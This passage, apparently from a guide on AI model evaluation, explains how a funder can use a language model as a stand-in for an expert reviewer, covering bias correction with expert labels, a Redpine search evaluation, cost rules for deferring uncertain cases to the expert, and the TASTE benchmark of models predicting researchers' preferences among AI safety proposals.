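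The funder can subtract 0.3 from every score to correct the average, but individual scores will still be unreliable because the gaps between the model's scores and the expert's have a standard deviation of 0.6. If a proposal's corrected score is 3.5, the expert's own score could easily be anywhere from about 2.3 to 4.7. The funder can't tell whether this proposal qualifies if it pays for those she would give at least a 4.

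An overall correction can also be wrong for part of the set. The stand-in might score laboratory studies 0.8 too high and field experiments 0.2 too low, an average of 0.3 too high if the two are equally common. To compare the errors for the two kinds of study, the funder needs a sample of her scores for each. It also needs new scores from her if applicants start using an assistant trained against the stand-in, because over-optimisation changes the stand-in's errors.

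#### A corrected estimate in practice

A company evaluation shows how much uncertainty the correction can reveal. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested their own company's search service for scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 answered 179 biomedical questions twice, once with only ordinary web search and once with both web search and the Redpine service. Each question came with two to four claims that a good answer should state, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged which of them each answer contained.

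The share of claims stated was 10.0 percentage points higher with the service, according to the judge's verdicts (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 14.2). Three experts then labelled answers to 40 of the questions without knowing which answers had used the service. Correcting the estimate with their labels raised the gain to 15.5 points but widened the interval to −1.9 to 33.0. This interval includes zero, so the corrected result doesn't establish that the service helped.

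The judge's interval was much narrower because it accounted for variation between questions but not for the judge's errors. The corrected interval accounts for both. Dorm and Vesterbacka say that the experts' labels support the direction of the gain, but that its size still depends on the judge's estimate.

The choice of questions made the interval especially wide. The judge found no difference between the two answers on 88 of the 179 questions, but the experts labelled only two of these, so those two had to represent about half of the set. If the experts' result for one of them had changed by 50 points, the overall estimate would have moved by roughly 12 points.

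The 22 questions that all three experts labelled also show how much such weights matter. On these questions, the experts found a gain of 24.9 points and the judge found 29.9, yet the corrected estimate for the whole set is higher than the judge's. A funder should make sure the expert sees enough of the cases in which the stand-in found nothing interesting.

The same evaluation illustrates the problem with the alternative annotator test. Dorm and Vesterbacka noted that the test gets easier the more a panel disagrees. Sonnet 5 beat all three experts with an ε of .2, but the experts' agreement with each other was only .53 on whether an answer stated a claim and .49 when they also had to say whether it contradicted one. Dorm and Vesterbacka had set minimums of .80 and .667 for these figures before the labelling began, so they declined to call Sonnet 5 an adequate judge.

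### Sending uncertain cases to the expert

A funder that needs individual decisions can let the stand-in handle the easy cases and send the rest to the expert. In selective prediction, a model decides only when it is confident enough. Learning to defer goes further by training the system to predict whether the person would do better on a given case, since an expert may also be unreliable on the cases that are hard for the model. The basic rule is to ask the expert if

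(model's chance of error − expert's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of asking

When the aim is to reproduce the expert's decision, her chance of error is zero by definition. Suppose her review costs £50 and a decision that differs from hers costs the funder £400 on average. Asking her is worthwhile if the stand-in's chance of error is above 50 / 400 = 12.5%.

| Stand-in's chance of error | Proposals | Expected errors | Cost if the stand-in decides | Cost of asking the expert |
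|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | £4,800 | £30,000 |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | £10,000 | £12,500 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | £18,000 | £7,500 |

The funder should send her only the 150 proposals in the last row. This costs £22,300 in total, compared with £32,800 if the stand-in decides everything and £50,000 if she does. It also reduces the stand-in's errors from 82 to 37.

Some uncertain cases aren't worth the expert's time. If she would fund a borderline proposal half the time and reject it the other half, even a perfect stand-in has a 50% chance of error. She would give a decision if asked, but she might have decided the opposite a week later. If the funder wants her usual verdict rather than today's, she is as likely to be wrong as the stand-in, so under the rule, the funder shouldn't ask her.

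#### When the stand-in is confident and wrong

The rule works only if the stand-in estimates its own errors accurately. Suppose 60 of the 600 apparently safe proposals use a new method, and the stand-in is wrong about half of them although it estimates its chance of error at 2%. The rule sends none of these 60 to the expert, so the stand-in makes about 30 errors on them instead of about one. The extra errors cost about £11,500, more than the £10,500 saved by referring the uncertain cases.

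Missing facts cause the same problem, because nothing in the proposal's text gives the stand-in a reason to be unsure. The stand-in may also be confident on deviation items, because those proposals have all the features that would persuade most reviewers.

The funder can look for such errors by having the expert review a random sample of the proposals that the stand-in would have decided alone. In this example, a sample of 50 from the 600 would contain about 3.4 errors on average, compared with one if the stand-in's estimates were right. A single sample might be too small to show this difference reliably, but samples from several rounds would show it. If the funder also samples the uncertain cases, it can use all the expert's scores to correct the stand-in's average, as long as it weights them to match the full set of proposals.

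An expert who can review only 50 proposals in total can't do all of this. The funder might give her the 30 on which the stand-in is least certain and 20 chosen at random from the rest. She would catch fewer errors among the uncertain proposals this way, but without the random 20, the funder would have no way to discover errors among the rest.

### A test that the models mostly failed

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether a capable language model can stand in for an expert without seeing any examples of the expert's judgment. The task, judging proposals for AI safety research, is close to grant review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.

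At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After that, when a researcher reported strong confidence in a judgment, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

In Baig and colleagues' benchmark, a model has to choose which of two proposals one researcher preferred. They kept only pairs for which this researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

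| Who chose | Matched the researcher's preference |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (85 pairs) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 60% |
| The weakest model | About 41% |

The 77% agreement for the other researchers is an estimate, because often no single one of them had scored both proposals in a pair. For those pairs, the comparison uses scores from two people, so a difference in leniency can reverse the preference. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

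These results give a funder little reason to let an untrained model replace a reviewer. The researchers had already removed the hardest cases, and the best model was still wrong on 40% of the rest. Given the costs in the earlier example, the funder should ask the expert about any proposal where the model is that likely to be wrong.

Changing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A funder can easily check for this by running each comparison in both orders and referring it to the expert if the stand-in's choice changes. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question.

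The benchmark is too small to rank the models precisely. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and most of the differences between models could be luck. More capable models have come out since these results from August 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

TASTE also doesn't test stand-ins for individual researchers. Each label comes from one person, but the benchmark combines several people's labels into a single score. The models in the main test saw the researchers' scoring instructions but none of their past scores. In a separate experiment, adding examples helped some models and not others. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, which Baig and colleagues consider a flawed shortcut. For a stand-in, though, learning those preferences could be part of matching a researcher's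 judgment, as long as they also predict that researcher's later scores.

The full dataset could support a more direct test. Each researcher scored about 54 proposals on average, enough to give a model 30 of one person's scores and test it on the other 24. The comparison would be a model given 30 scores from other researchers. Twenty-four proposals are too few to judge a stand-in for any one researcher, but averaging the results over all ten would be more informative.
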